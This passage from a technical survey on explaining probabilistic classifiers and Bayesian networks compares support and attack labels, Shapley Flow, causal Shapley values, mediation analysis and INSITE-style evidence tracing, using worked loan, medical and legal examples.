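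No single change would alter the decision for an applicant with none of the qualifications, either. If this applicant gains work experience, the classifier still rejects them, but grades become critical, so good grades would now secure admission. Albini and colleagues tested how well the labels guide such step-by-step changes. They changed the inputs of each case until the prediction flipped, picking a critical influence where there was one and otherwise a potential one. This took 4.7 changes on average for a classifier that predicts a US congressman's party from 16 votes, against 9.5 when they picked inputs at random. For a classifier of parole violations, it took 2.1 changes against 3.0. Unlike the random method, the guided method also included a search for the change that left the fewest potential influences, so some of the gain may come from the search.

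Critical influences can form a chain. If there is exactly one path of influences from x to y and every link on it is critical, then changing x changes y, as long as the other influencers along the path stay the same. Savings have one path to approval, through income, and an applicant with small savings instead of large ones would be refused. Employment also influences approval through income, and both links are critical, but it has a direct link to approval as well, so the guarantee does not apply. With soft passing, the applicant with large savings who is not self-employed still gets the loan. A reader who followed the critical labels from employment to approval would wrongly expect the decision to change.

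In one parole case, the classifier predicted that a white woman would not violate parole, and both her race and her sex were critical, meaning that changing either one would have reversed the prediction. This is a strong sign of bias in the classifier. Most parole and voting cases had no critical influences, including 547 of the 675 parole cases and 375 of the 435 voting records. Critical influences were much more common in Child, a published Bayesian network for diagnosing disease in babies, which has many classified variables between the clinical reports and the disease. In one case where the network predicted lung disease, its classification of the lung tissue as abnormal was critical to that prediction, and grunting was critical to the classification of the tissue.

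Finding critical influences takes little computation, because the number of cases to check grows with the total number of values the influencers can take. For potential influences, it grows with the number of combinations of those values. The 16 yes-or-no votes have 32 values in total but 65,536 combinations. In the extended version of the influence-driven paper, Rago and colleagues could not compute the counterfactual labels for two data sets with 12 and 20 inputs, most of them with more than two values.

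The same version contains a proposition that every critical influence is also a monotonic support, which is true for a target with two values but can fail for one with three. Say a lender can approve an application, refer it to a colleague or refuse it. For one applicant, approval has probability 0.40, referral 0.35 and refusal 0.25, so the classifier approves. If changing one two-valued input changed these probabilities to 0.45, 0.55 and 0, the classifier would refer the application instead, which makes the input critical. But approval would also become more probable, so the input is an attack under the monotonic test. A lender with more than two outcomes should therefore compute both sets of labels.

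### Holding the other variables fixed or recomputing them

To label the link from A to Y, the calculation above changed employment and held the income judgement at high. It is unclear whether Rago and colleagues' formula also holds the income judgement fixed. Their input must assign values to A and B, but assigning values to intermediate variables is optional. The formula changes A and keeps every other assigned value. If M has no assigned value, the classifier recalculates it from A = 0 and B = 1, and the result depends on how the classifier passes M on.

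| Treatment of M when A changes | P(Y = 1) with A = 1 | P(Y = 1) with A = 0 | Label for A to Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| held at high income | 0.6 | 0.9 | attack |
| recomputed, hard passing | 0.6 | 0.4 | support |
| recomputed, soft passing | 0.55 | 0.55 | none |

The same link in the same classifier can thus be labelled an attack, a support or neither. This ambiguity matters whenever a variable influences a target both directly and through another variable. In the weather model, for example, temperature affects the decision to play outside directly and through the rain prediction.

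Most of the evidence in the extended paper favours holding M fixed. In the text that introduces both tests, all other influencers keep their values. The section on cost suggests splitting a chain into separate naive Bayes classifiers, and in the loan example the classifier for Y would then take M as one of its inputs. The paper also defines a principle called dialectical monotonicity, under which changing a supporter must lower the probability of the target's current value and changing an attacker must raise it. This principle applies only when every other influencer keeps its predicted value.

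The paper's proposition that monotonic labels always satisfy this principle is strong evidence that M is meant to stay fixed. If the classifier recomputed M with hard passing, the link from A to Y would be a support. But changing A while income stays high raises the probability of approval from 0.6 to 0.9, which the principle forbids for a support, so the proposition would be false for the loan classifier. If M stays fixed, the proposition follows directly from the definition, which is consistent with Rago and colleagues proving it "by inspection".

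The formula needs a small change to match this reading. The test has to assign values to all the influencers of the target and leave the target itself open. For Y, this means fixing M and changing A, and for M, it means fixing B and changing A. Adding M = 1 to the input would not be enough, because a variable with an assigned value has probability 1 of taking that value. Changing A or B would then make no difference to M, and both links to M would lose their labels.

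Albini and colleagues use the opposite reading in their later work on descriptive accuracy, where their notation makes the choice explicit. Changing an input means running the whole classifier on the changed input, which recomputes everything between that input and the target. Their example is a chain in which no variable has two routes to the same target, so both readings give the same labels. For the loan classifier, their notation would change the attack to a support under hard passing.

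Holding M fixed is better when the explanation includes M, because the links from A to M and from M to Y already show how employment helps the applicant through income. Recomputing M would count that help again on the direct link and hide the penalty there.

A reasonable objection to holding income fixed while changing A is that the resulting combination may never occur. With hard passing, the loan classifier judges income to be high only for self-employed applicants with large savings. It never combines high income with A = 0 (not self-employed), so the 0.9 that makes A an attacker has no effect on any decision. It could affect one if an applicant who is not self-employed proved a high income and the lender overrode the classifier's judgement. The objection is weaker with soft passing, because the classifier uses the 0.9 in every calculation for applicants who are not self-employed. Albini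 and colleagues' original counterfactual labels avoid such combinations because they compare only cases that the classifier can produce.

Soft passing also leaves open what should stay fixed. One option is to fix income at its most probable value, in which case self-employment lowers the probability of approval from 0.9 to 0.6. Another is to fix the whole income distribution of 0.9 and 0.1. The probability of approval is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85 without self-employment and 0.55 with it, so the label is still attack. The two options could give different labels if self-employment raised the probability of approval at one income level and lowered it at the other.

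### Tests on six data sets

Rago and colleagues compared the monotonic and stochastic tests with LIME and SHAP on six classifiers. Three were naive Bayes classifiers, for the congressional votes, German credit records and COMPAS, a data set about reoffending. The other three were chains. One assigns six emotion labels from 72 inputs, and the other two were built from the published Bayesian networks Asia and Child. The table gives the share of the classifier's influences that each test labelled, and the share of labelled influences that violated dialectical monotonicity.

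| Data set | Labelled by monotonic test | Labelled by stochastic test | Violations, stochastic test | Violations, LIME | Violations, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 100% | 100% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| German | 51.6% | 100% | 18.5% | 20.8% | 19.8% |
| COMPAS | 65.7% | 100% | 12.3% | 12.5% | 22.7% |
| Emotions | 15.7% | 80.9% | 12.0% | 11.9% | 8.9% |
| Asia | 100% | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
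| Child | 80.5% | 100% | 7.1% | 2.5% | 5.6% |

All variables in Votes and Asia have two values, so the two tests must agree on those datasets. On the others, the monotonic test often left a large part of the classifier unexplained. It did worst on Emotions, where each input was a number that Rago and colleagues had divided into nine ranges. An influence got a label only if the input's actual range gave a higher probability than all eight other ranges, or a lower probability than all eight.

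Labelled links between two classified variables made up 64.0 per cent of all influences in Child and 62.5 per cent in Asia. LIME and SHAP cannot show any of these links. In Emotions they made up only 1.1 per cent, because the links among its six labels are few compared with those from its 72 inputs.

The columns on violations omit the monotonic test because it was defined to satisfy the principle. They show how often the other methods violate the principle, but can't show whether satisfying it produces better explanations. On the three naive Bayes classifiers, the stochastic test had fewer violations than LIME and SHAP, though its lead over LIME on COMPAS was only 0.2 percentage points. On Child, it had more violations than either. Rago and colleagues suggest this may be because its explanations of chains include intermediate links, while those of LIME and SHAP do not.

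The extended version adds three data sets and reports that the stochastic test does significantly better on all the naive Bayes classifiers. Its figures for the parole data do not support this, because 13.3 per cent of influences are in violation for the stochastic test and 13.2 per cent for LIME.

That version also measures how often the methods agree on the links from inputs to outputs. On the six naive Bayes classifiers, the stochastic test and LIME agreed on 83.6 to 99.1 per cent of these links, so the stochastic labels add little to the signs of LIME's scores when a classifier has no intermediate variables. On Child, the two agreed on only 9.2 per cent. The methods' definitions explain much of this gap, because LIME scores direct links from inputs to the disease, and most of these do not exist in the classifier.

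In one case from Child, the network predicted TGA, a heart defect in which the two main arteries are swapped, with probability 87.9 per cent. Rago and colleagues report that changing the baby's age made this diagnosis more probable, although SHAP had given age a positive score, which would lead a reader to expect the opposite. In the monotonic explanation, age attacked an intermediate variable that records whether the baby is sick, and had no direct link to the disease. Two of the clinical observations had no role in that explanation.

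The monotonic and stochastic tests need one call to the classifier for the actual case and one for each alternative value of each influencer. This came to at most 60 calls for Child, while LIME used 5,000 with its default settings. At 40 milliseconds a call, the slowest speed in the experiments, 60 calls take 2.4 seconds and 5,000 take 200 seconds. This comparison overstates LIME's disadvantage, because Child has only 1,080 possible inputs, and calling the classifier once on each would give LIME all the information it could use. That is still far more than 60 calls, and the difference grows with the number of inputs. The two tests use no random sampling, so they give the same explanation every time.

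### Interactions and dependent inputs

All the classifiers in these experiments use the independence assumption of naive Bayes, which makes the labels unusually consistent. In a naive Bayes classifier with a two-valued output, a given change to an input multiplies the odds of the output by the same factor whatever the other inputs are. The label of an influence therefore depends only on the influencer's value and the target's current value.

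The approval table of the loan classifier happens to fit this pattern. A judgement of high income multiplies the odds of approval by 13.5 whether or not the applicant is self-employed. The income table does not fit, because self-employment multiplies the odds of high income by 21 when savings are large and by about 3.9 when they are small, so no naive Bayes classifier could produce it. The tests still work on the income table because they need only the probabilities, but the two support labels do not show that self-employment and savings reinforce each other.

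Other interactions can reverse a label from one case to the next. Potyka, Yin and Toni point out in *On the Tradeoff Between Correctness and Completeness in Argumentative Explainable AI* that a feature may have a positive effect in one region of the inputs and a negative effect in another. A label therefore applies only to the applicant it was computed for.

An interaction can also leave both inputs without a label. Suppose the probability of high income were 0.9 for anyone who is self-employed, has large savings, or both, and 0.1 for everyone else. For an applicant with both, changing either one alone would leave the probability at 0.9, so the monotonic and stochastic tests would label neither influence. The explanation would show high income supporting approval, but not what accounts for the high income. The counterfactual labels handle this case better because they would mark both inputs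 as potential influences, since each one determines the income judgement when the other is absent.

Tree-augmented naive Bayes classifiers add arrows between inputs, for example from savings to employment. Rago and colleagues turn an arrow into an influence only if it starts at a classified variable, so their explanations leave these arrows out, even though the classifier uses the dependencies to compute its probabilities. They also leave for future work classifiers that draw inferences between variables not connected by an arrow.

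The stochastic test also ignores dependencies in its weights, because it weights the alternative values of savings by how common they are among all applicants, regardless of the applicant's employment. Suppose that small and large savings are equally common overall, but that large savings are four times as common as small ones among the self-employed. For the earlier applicant with medium savings, the test weights the two alternatives equally and gets an average of 0.6, so medium savings support the judgement of high income. If the weights came only from self-employed applicants, the average would be 0.78 and the same savings would count as an attack.

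## Putting numbers on the links between variables

Support and attack labels show the direction of an influence but not its size. For the approved loan applicant, self-employment supports the judgement of high income and attacks approval, but the labels alone don't show that these two effects cancel. Attributions for the links can show this, but only if they share a scale. SDA-LIME and SDA-SHAP apply LIME or SHAP to each step of the classifier separately, so their scales differ from step to step. Shapley Flow measures every link by its effect on the final output.

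### Scoring each step separately

SDA stands for structural descriptive accuracy, the requirement that an explanation connect two variables only where the classifier does. Albini and colleagues take the connections from the classifier itself. In a chain, they follow from which results feed into which classifiers. In a Bayesian network, each classified variable is linked to its Markov boundary, the smallest set of variables that makes it independent of all the others. The procedure then has four steps:

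1. Find a classified variable whose influencers are all inputs.
2. Run LIME or SHAP on the part of the classifier that computes this variable, and give each influencer's score to its link.
3. Treat the variable as an input from then on.
4. Repeat until every link has a score.

In the loan classifier, the income judgement comes first. Suppose again that A and B are independent and that each equals 1 half the time. The probability of high income is then 0.4 on average, 0.6 if one of the applicant's two inputs is known, and 0.9 if both are. Each link into M gets

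½ (0.6 − 0.4) + ½ (0.9 − 0.6) = +0.25

For the approval step, M = 1 becomes an input. The approval table equals 0.4 + 0.5M − 0.3A, with no interaction between income and employment. For a linear model like this, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes, a SHAP score is the coefficient times the difference between the actual value and the average. If M also equals 1 half the time in the background data, the scores are:

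M to Y: 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = +0.25

A to Y: −0.3 × (1 − 0.5) = −0.15

With equal weights, SDA-LIME gives +0.40 to each link into M, +0.50 to the link from M to Y and −0.30 to the link from A to Y. These scores are larger than the SHAP scores because a LIME coefficient estimates the effect of changing a variable from 0 to 1, while SHAP compares the actual value with an average.

Working step by step removes connections that the classifier does not contain, but SHAP's other problems remain. In Albini and colleagues' financial example, SHAP credited a currency devaluation with contributing to a problematic external event. SDA-SHAP instead gives the devaluation a score of +0.04 for contributing to an intermediate variable, a drop in consumer confidence, but removing the devaluation alone would not change the probability of that drop either.

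### The background of an intermediate variable

The background for an input can come from data about applicants. An intermediate variable has more than one possible background, and Albini and colleagues' definition does not specify which to use. Setting M to 1 half the time is simple and gives the link from M to Y a value of +0.25, but the average probability of high income in the income table is 0.4. With that background, the link has a value of 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = +0.30. With hard passing, the classifier judges income to be high for only one of the four kinds of applicant, so the background is 0.25 and the link has a value of +0.375.

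The direct penalty changes in the same way. If 80 per cent of applicants are self-employed, the link from A to Y is −0.06 instead of −0.15, although the approval table still subtracts 0.3 for every self-employed applicant. The signs stay the same here because the table has no interactions and the applicant has the highest value of both variables. The sizes can be compared only between explanations that use the same background.

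### Why step-by-step scores do not add up along a path

Self-employment affects approval through income, and each of the two links has a score of +0.25. The first score is a change in the probability of high income and the second is a change in the probability of approval, so neither their sum nor their product is meaningful.

Soft passing makes it possible to convert an effect on income into an effect on approval. Employment raises the probability of high income by 0.25, which raises the probability of approval by 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. Subtracting the direct penalty of 0.15 leaves −0.025, exactly the score that ordinary SHAP gave employment. That score combines a moderate benefit through income with a slightly larger direct penalty. The same conversion gives savings +0.125, which also matches ordinary SHAP.

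The conversion works because the probability of approval is a linear function of the probability of high income. With hard passing, a rise of 0.25 in the probability of high income affects approval only if it moves that probability across one half. Step-by-step scores are therefore useful for checking one part of a classifier, such as the income table, but measuring how much employment mattered to the final decision requires a different method.

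### Shapley Flow

Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020), in *Shapley Flow*, explain the difference between the output for a case and the output for a background case. They treat each link as a channel that carries the current value of one variable to the next. If a link is switched off, its target continues to use the background value. When either of two influences would be enough on its own, switching off one link changes nothing, so the method averages over different orders of switching the links on:

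1. Set every variable to its background value, and add a starting node with a link to each input.
2. Follow one path from the starting node to the output, updating each variable on the way.
3. Credit the resulting change in the output to every link on that path.
4. Go back to the last variable with an unused outgoing link and continue from there, until no links remain.
5. Repeat this for every ordering of each variable's outgoing links, and average the results.

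The credit for a link e is the sum of the average credits for the paths p that contain it:

φ(e) = Σ φ(p)

With soft passing, the loan classifier's output is 0.4 + 0.5 × P(M = 1) − 0.3A. The background applicant also has large savings but is not self-employed, so only A changes. If the path through income comes first, the output rises from 0.55 to 0.85, and the direct link then lowers it back to 0.55. The other order gives the same credits, +0.30 through income and −0.30 directly, which match the two cancelling effects calculated earlier.

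Both links on the path through income show +0.30. This is the same change in approval at two points on the path, so the two values should not be added. The credits of separate paths can be added, and here they sum to zero. The table gives the results for other backgrounds.

| Background | A to M | B to M | M to Y | A to Y | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0, B = 1 | +0.30 | 0 | +0.30 | −0.30 | 0 |
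| A = 1, B = 0 | 0 | +0.30 | +0.30 | 0 | +0.30 |
| A = 0, B = 0 | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.40 | −0.30 | +0.10 |
| average over all four combinations | +0.125 | +0.125 | +0.25 | −0.15 | +0.10 |

The last row gives the two links into Y the same scores as SDA-SHAP. For M to Y this is a coincidence, because SDA-SHAP computes 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) while Shapley Flow computes 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.4). The links into M have half their SDA-SHAP scores because Shapley Flow measures them by their effect on approval.

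Wang and colleagues prove that only one attribution satisfies four axioms about cuts. A cut divides the graph into an input side and an output side, with every link between them pointing towards the output.

- Efficiency: the links across any cut add up to the whole change in output.
- Linearity: the attribution for a weighted sum of models is the weighted sum of their attributions.
- Dummy player: a link that never changes the output gets zero.
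- Boundary consistency: a link that crosses two different cuts has the same attribution in both.

In the third row, a cut just after the inputs gives 0.20 + 0.20 − 0.30 = 0.10, and a cut just before the output gives 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10. The link from A to Y crosses both cuts, so its −0.30 appears in both sums. Efficiency and boundary consistency together imply that the credit entering an intermediate variable equals the credit leaving it. They are also the reason the procedure follows each path to the end. If A and B both updated M before M passed anything on, the output would rise by 0.40 in one step, and there would be no basis for dividing that rise between A and B.

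Shapley Flow also satisfies a form of implementation invariance in which revealing intermediate variables adds detail without changing the total credit each input receives. For the lookup table that imitates the loan classifier, with the background in the third row, employment gets −0.10 and savings +0.20. The totals are the same for the original classifier, but employment's −0.10 is split into +0.20 through income and −0.30 directly.

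Wang and colleagues tested Shapley Flow on linear models, where they could calculate the true direct and indirect effects. It had no error for either, while ordinary SHAP was exact only for direct effects. This mainly confirms that the method computes what they designed it to compute. Their test on census income data is more informative. They averaged the attributions for 1,000 people and found that the direct and indirect effects of age and sex had opposite signs, so opposing effects like those of self-employment also occur in models trained on real data.

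### Direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of a treatment's effect on an outcome goes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) restates computer scientist Judea Pearl's standard definitions. For the loan classifier, the treatment is self-employment, the mediator is the income judgement, and savings stay large.

- The total effect is the change in the output when A goes from 0 to 1 and M responds: 0.55 − 0.55 = 0.
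- The controlled direct effect is the change when A goes from 0 to 1 and M is held at a chosen value: −0.30 at either income level.
- The natural direct effect is the change when A goes from 0 to 1 but M keeps the distribution it had under A = 0: 0.25 − 0.55 = −0.30.
- The natural indirect effect is the change when A stays at 0 but M takes the distribution it would have under A = 1: 0.85 − 0.55 = +0.30.

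Estimating natural effects in a medical study takes strong assumptions, because nobody can observe a patient who receives a treatment while the mediator takes the value it would have had without the treatment. With a classifier, anyone who has both tables can calculate these effects.

Shapley Flow agrees with these definitions here because income and employment do not interact in the approval table. Suppose the lender raises the probability of approval for self-employed applicants with high income from 0.6 to 0.8. The total effect of self-employment becomes 0.73 − 0.55 = +0.18. The natural direct effect is −0.24 and the natural indirect effect is still +0.30, but they add up to 0.06. The missing 0.12 comes from the interaction. Statisticians can assign it to the indirect path, which brings the indirect effect to +0.42. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) gives the older name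 for this result, the total indirect effect. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) proves an identity that assigns the interaction to the direct path instead. The total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change, here 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18.

| Order of the changes | Through income | Directly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| direct link first | +0.42 | −0.24 | +0.18 |
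| income first | +0.30 | −0.12 | +0.18 |
| Shapley Flow (average) | +0.36 | −0.18 | +0.18 |

*Estimating Treatment Effects Through Intermediate-Event Pathways with Multi-State Data* (2026) reaches the same solution for patients who move between stages of a disease. The effect of a treatment on one set of transitions depends on whether the other transitions happen at the treated or the untreated rate, and with either choice the effects don't add up to the total. Averaging over all orders removes this dependence. The drawback in the loan example is that no single change to the applicant or the classifier would raise the probability of approval by 0.36 or lower it by 0.18. If the interaction is large, showing the first two rows of the table is more informative than showing their average.

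### Sharing credit among variables

Two other extensions of SHAP use a causal graph but give credit to variables instead of links. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, drop the requirement that equally informative variables get equal credit. In the version that favours root causes, they average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep all the orders but treat each known variable as set by an intervention, which affects the variables downstream of it but not those upstream.

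The rows below compare them on the loan example. The approval step is treated as the model, with M = 1 as one of its inputs, and the classifier's own links are used as the causal graph. Each row adds up to 0.15, the difference between 0.6 and the average of 0.45.

| Method | A | B | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary SHAP | −0.15 | 0 | +0.30 |
| causal Shapley values | −0.09 | +0.06 | +0.18 |
| asymmetric Shapley values | −0.025 | +0.125 | +0.05 |

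Ordinary SHAP includes only direct effects, so it gives savings no credit. Asymmetric values give the inputs all the credit for the income they predict, leaving M with only 0.05, which comes from treating a 0.9 probability as certain. Causal values fall between these two because savings get credit only in the orders where they come before income. Heskes and colleagues also split each score into direct and indirect parts, which are −0.15 and +0.06 for employment. The split reveals the penalty, but the indirect part is less than half of the 0.125 that Shapley Flow assigns to the same path.

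Wang and colleagues object that such methods lower a variable's credit just because the graph also includes something downstream of it. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives the example of a chain from X to M to Y, where Y depends directly only on M. Causal and ordinary Shapley values both assign 0.25 to X and 0.25 to M. Shapley Flow would assign the full 0.5 to each link, since the whole change passes through both.

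Asymmetric values come closer to mediation analysis. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) finds that, in a simple linear model, the asymmetric value equals the total effect. But adding a link with no effect to the graph can change these values sharply. Heskes and colleagues consider a model of XOR with two independent inputs, each of which scores ¼ when the output is 1. Adding a causal link of zero strength from the first input to the second changes the asymmetric scores to 0 and ½, while the causal values stay the same.

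Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, criticise asymmetric values because a cause never gets credit for what it achieves together with its effects, and Shapley Flow because an intermediate variable gets no credit for what it contributes on its own. The second criticism is true of the bare graph, but Wang and colleagues attach a noise node to each variable to account for whatever its other influences don't explain. If the refused applicant proves a high income and the lender sets M = 1, the change comes from M's noise node and adds 0.5 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.35 to the probability of approval. Sun and colleagues propose DAG-SHAP, which also intervenes on individual links. They show that only DAG-SHAP satisfies four properties, but they chose the properties themselves, and the result doesn't settle which method a reader should prefer.

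### Graphs that are wrong or describe the world

The loan calculations above use the classifier's own links, and errors in such a graph are often detectable. If someone adds a link from savings to approval, Shapley Flow assigns it zero because the approval table does not use savings. If someone omits the direct link from employment, the remaining path gives a rise of 0.30 when A changes from 0 to 1, but the classifier's output does not change. This mismatch points to a missing link.

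Most work on attribution along graphs instead uses a graph of how the inputs cause one another in the world. Suppose the approved applicant built up large savings because they became self-employed. With the background A = 0 and B = 0, a link from A to B now carries the +0.20 that previously belonged to savings alone. Employment's total credit changes from −0.10 to +0.10, although the classifier is the same. The new total may be a good measure of how self-employment affects people's chances of a loan, but it is a poor measure of how the lender's model treats self-employment, because the model does not infer savings from employment.

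Frye and colleagues found a similar shift in a neural network that predicts income from census data. Sex had a relatively small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it predicts marital status, occupation and working hours, which the network also uses. The result is relevant to discrimination, but it reflects both what the network does and how jobs and income are distributed in society.

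A world graph is also much harder to check. The software package *shapr* (2025) requires the user to supply at least a partial causal order and, for causal values, to state which groups of variables share a hidden common cause. *Causal SHAP* (2025) estimates the strength of the links from data, which reduces the user's work but adds estimation error. Wang and colleagues say they drew their graph for a model of survival from a limited understanding of the causes, and they describe it as an oversimplification. Their noise nodes absorb whatever the listed causes fail to predict, so the attributions add up even if the graph lacks a real link, and a correct sum is no evidence that the graph is right.

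## Following evidence through unobserved variables in a Bayesian network

The classifiers in the earlier sections compute in one direction, from inputs through intermediate variables to an output. In a general Bayesian network, evidence can travel with the arrows or against them. For example, a doctor can enter a symptom and ask about a disease, or enter a disease and ask which symptoms to expect. The intermediate variables are usually unobserved, so inference sums over their possible values. To explain a result, a method has to show how the evidence changed the probabilities of these unobserved variables.

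### Evidence in a three-variable chain

Suppose disease T causes condition I, which causes finding E. The disease has a probability of 0.1. The condition has a probability of 0.8 in patients with the disease and 0.1 in others. The finding has a probability of 0.9 with the condition and 0.2 without it. Before any examination, the probability of the condition is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17. Observing the finding raises it:

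P(I | E) = 0.17 × 0.9 / (0.17 × 0.9 + 0.83 × 0.2) = 0.153 / 0.319 = 0.48

The network updates the probability of the disease by summing over the condition. The finding has a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76 in patients with the disease and 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27 in patients without it.

P(T | E) = 0.1 × 0.76 / (0.1 × 0.76 + 0.9 × 0.27) = 0.076 / 0.319 = 0.24

The likelihood ratio of a finding is its probability if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. The finding has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5 for the condition, but only 0.76 / 0.27 = 2.8 for the disease. The ratio is lower for the disease because some patients have the condition without the disease and some have the disease without the condition. Even knowing for certain that a patient has the condition would give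 a ratio of only 0.8 / 0.1 = 8 for the disease, so no finding that bears on the disease solely through the condition can have a higher ratio than that.

An early method by Madigan, Mosurski and Almond shows this loss in a diagram. According to *Explaining Inference on a Population of Independent Agents Using Bayesian Networks* (Šutovský, 2013), they measured the weight of evidence as 100 times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio and drew each link as a channel with a coloured band inside. The channel's width is the weight the link would carry if the intermediate variable were known, and the band's width is the weight it carries now. The channel from condition to disease would be 90 wide and its band 45. The diagram requires a network with only one path between each finding and the target, the variable the user is asking about.

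### Open and blocked paths

In a larger network, the first step is to find which paths can carry evidence. A path is any sequence of links, whichever way the arrows point, and each variable along it either leaves it open or blocks it.

Observing the middle variable on a path such as T → I → E blocks the path. A doctor who knows that the patient has the condition learns nothing more about the disease from the finding. Observing a common cause, where two arrows leave the middle variable, also blocks the path. A common effect, where two arrows meet, instead blocks the path until somebody observes it or one of its descendants. If every path between two variables is blocked, they are d-separated and therefore independent given the observations.

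Timmer, Meyer and colleagues (2016), in *A Two-phase Method for Extracting Explanatory Arguments from Bayesian Networks*, illustrate the common effect with a small criminal case. The suspect has a motive with probability 0.05. The probability that the suspect committed the crime is 0.5 with a motive and 0.01 without one, or 0.0345 overall. The suspect has an identical twin with probability 0.01. A DNA match is certain if the suspect committed the crime or has a twin, and otherwise has a probability of one in a million.

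Before the DNA test, whether the suspect has a twin has no bearing on guilt. A match raises the probability of guilt from 0.03 to 0.78. If the police then discover a twin, the probability falls back to 0.03, because the twin would account for the match whether or not the suspect was guilty. This is called explaining away. Guilt and a twin each make a match more probable, but once there is a match, each makes the other less probable. An explanation that chained the two positive links, from twin to match and from match to guilt, would wrongly conclude that a twin makes guilt more probable.

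### INSITE

Suermondt's INSITE (1992) was an early program for explaining inference in any Bayesian network. Suermondt and Cooper (1993) report a trial with anaesthesia residents and medical students in *An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference*. They describe INSITE's purpose as helping users who are surprised by a result. Such users may have lost track of a large set of findings, overlooked a conflict among them, not known how a finding bears on the target, or disagreed with the people who built the network. Given a network, a set of findings and a target, INSITE highlights the important findings and paths on a drawing of the network and adds text assembled from prepared fragments.

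Šutovský sets out the procedure in detail. INSITE scores a set of findings F by leaving it out and measuring how far the target's probabilities move:

cost(F) = Σ P(d | rest) × log [ P(d | rest) / P(d | all) ]

where d runs over the values of the target, "all" is the full set of findings and "rest" is that set without F. A cost counts as significant if it exceeds a threshold. The user sets the threshold indirectly, by giving a range within which changes in the target's probability would not matter. The program then goes through these steps:

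1. Find the important findings, by testing every subset if there is time and otherwise by leaving out one finding at a time.
2. Mark a finding as conflicting if leaving it out moves the target in a different direction from leaving out all the findings.
3. List the paths from the important findings to the target, ignoring variables that d-separation or their position in the graph makes irrelevant.
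4. Drop a path if the probabilities of some variable on it have hardly changed. An open common effect is exempt, because it can carry evidence between its causes without changing much itself.
5. Remove the remaining links from the network one at a time, and keep those whose removal makes a significant difference to the result.

In the three-variable chain, leaving out the finding changes the disease's probability distribution by 0.063 and the condition's by 0.211, using natural logarithms. The path therefore passes step 4 at any threshold the disease would pass. This always happens with one finding and one path, because a variable on the path changes at least as much as the target by this measure. Removing either link would leave the probability of the disease at 0.10 instead of 0.24, so step 5 keeps both links.

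Leaving out one finding at a time fails if findings duplicate each other. Suppose a clerk enters the same test result twice and the network models the second entry as an exact copy of the first. The probability of disease is still 0.24, and deleting either entry alone doesn't change it, so both score zero. INSITE checks for this by leaving out all the rejected findings together. Here the probability would drop to 0.10, which shows that the selection is unreliable.

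Step 4 has a gap that no such check covers. Suppose two independent switches are each on half the time, and a light comes on and a door opens exactly when the switches match. Seeing the light raises the probability that the door is open from 0.5 to 1, because it shows that the switches match. But each switch still has a 0.5 probability of being on. The rule considers each switch separately, and neither is a common effect, so it drops both paths from the light to the door. The explanation then contains an important finding with no route to the target.

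Šutovský points out a different weakness in step 5. Removing a link can change the target's probability even before any findings come in, in which case the effect on the final result no longer measures how much evidence the link carried.

### Support graphs

Timmer and colleagues work mainly on legal evidence, where judges and lawyers are more used to arguments than to probabilities. Their method first builds a support graph from a network and a target. This graph contains every route by which evidence could reach the target. The method then uses the findings to turn the graph into an argument.

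The support graph grows outwards from the target. A variable can get support from:

- a parent, as guilt does from a motive
- a child, as guilt does from a DNA match
- another parent of one of its children, as guilt does from a twin

The last kind of support is a direct link that bypasses the common effect. The algorithm gives every node a list of forbidden variables to keep routes from turning back or running through a common effect. For example, after it steps from crime to DNA match, twin is on the list, so the graph never contains the misleading chain from twin through match to crime. In the criminal case, motive, match and twin support the target, and a psychological report supports motive.

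The support graph does not depend on the findings, so it can stay the same when new evidence arrives. It also removes a common source of confusion about Bayesian networks, which is that reversing an arrow often doesn't change which variables are independent. Timmer and colleagues prove that all networks that differ only in this way have the same support graph.

In the second phase, the algorithm prunes branches that contain no findings and anything that lies behind an observed variable. It then works from the findings towards the target, choosing the better-supported value of each variable. It can measure support by the likelihood ratio, which is how much the findings changed the odds, or by the posterior odds, which are the odds after the findings are taken into account. Suppose the report confirms a motive and the DNA matches. The report has a probability of 0.6 with a motive and 0.1 without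 one, so it gives a likelihood ratio of 6 to 1 in favour of the motive. The report and the match together give a likelihood ratio of 409 to 1 in favour of guilt, which raises the probability of guilt to 0.94.

When strength is measured by posterior odds, a step can look stronger than its premises make it. The motive has odds of 8 to 1, although its only premise is the report, which by itself would give it a probability of just 0.24. The odds are higher because the DNA match makes guilt more probable, which in turn makes a motive more probable. The definition of strength treats the match as background evidence for the motive step, but the argument doesn't show the match at that step.

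The paper's larger example is a civil case about a car crash. The passenger says that the driver was speeding and lost control, and the driver says that the drunk passenger pulled the handbrake. The network has eleven variables, six of them observed. Tyre marks prove that the car skidded. A skid alone would support loss of control by about 9.9 to 1, since without loss of control the wheels would have had to lock. But the passenger was drunk, the police found the handbrake pulled, and the driver had mentioned it at once. These findings make locked wheels a likely explanation of the skid, so the support for loss of control falls to 1.25 to 1. Taken together, the evidence counts against speeding by 2.8 to 1.

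The resulting argument uses loss of control as a premise for the conclusion that the driver was not speeding, although loss of control is evidence of speeding. Timmer and colleagues intend each argument to include the reasons on both sides, so its conclusion holds "because or despite" the premises. The graph does not mark which premises support the conclusion and which oppose it, so a reader has to know the subject well enough to tell. The method is also limited to variables with two values because it uses the likelihood ratio.

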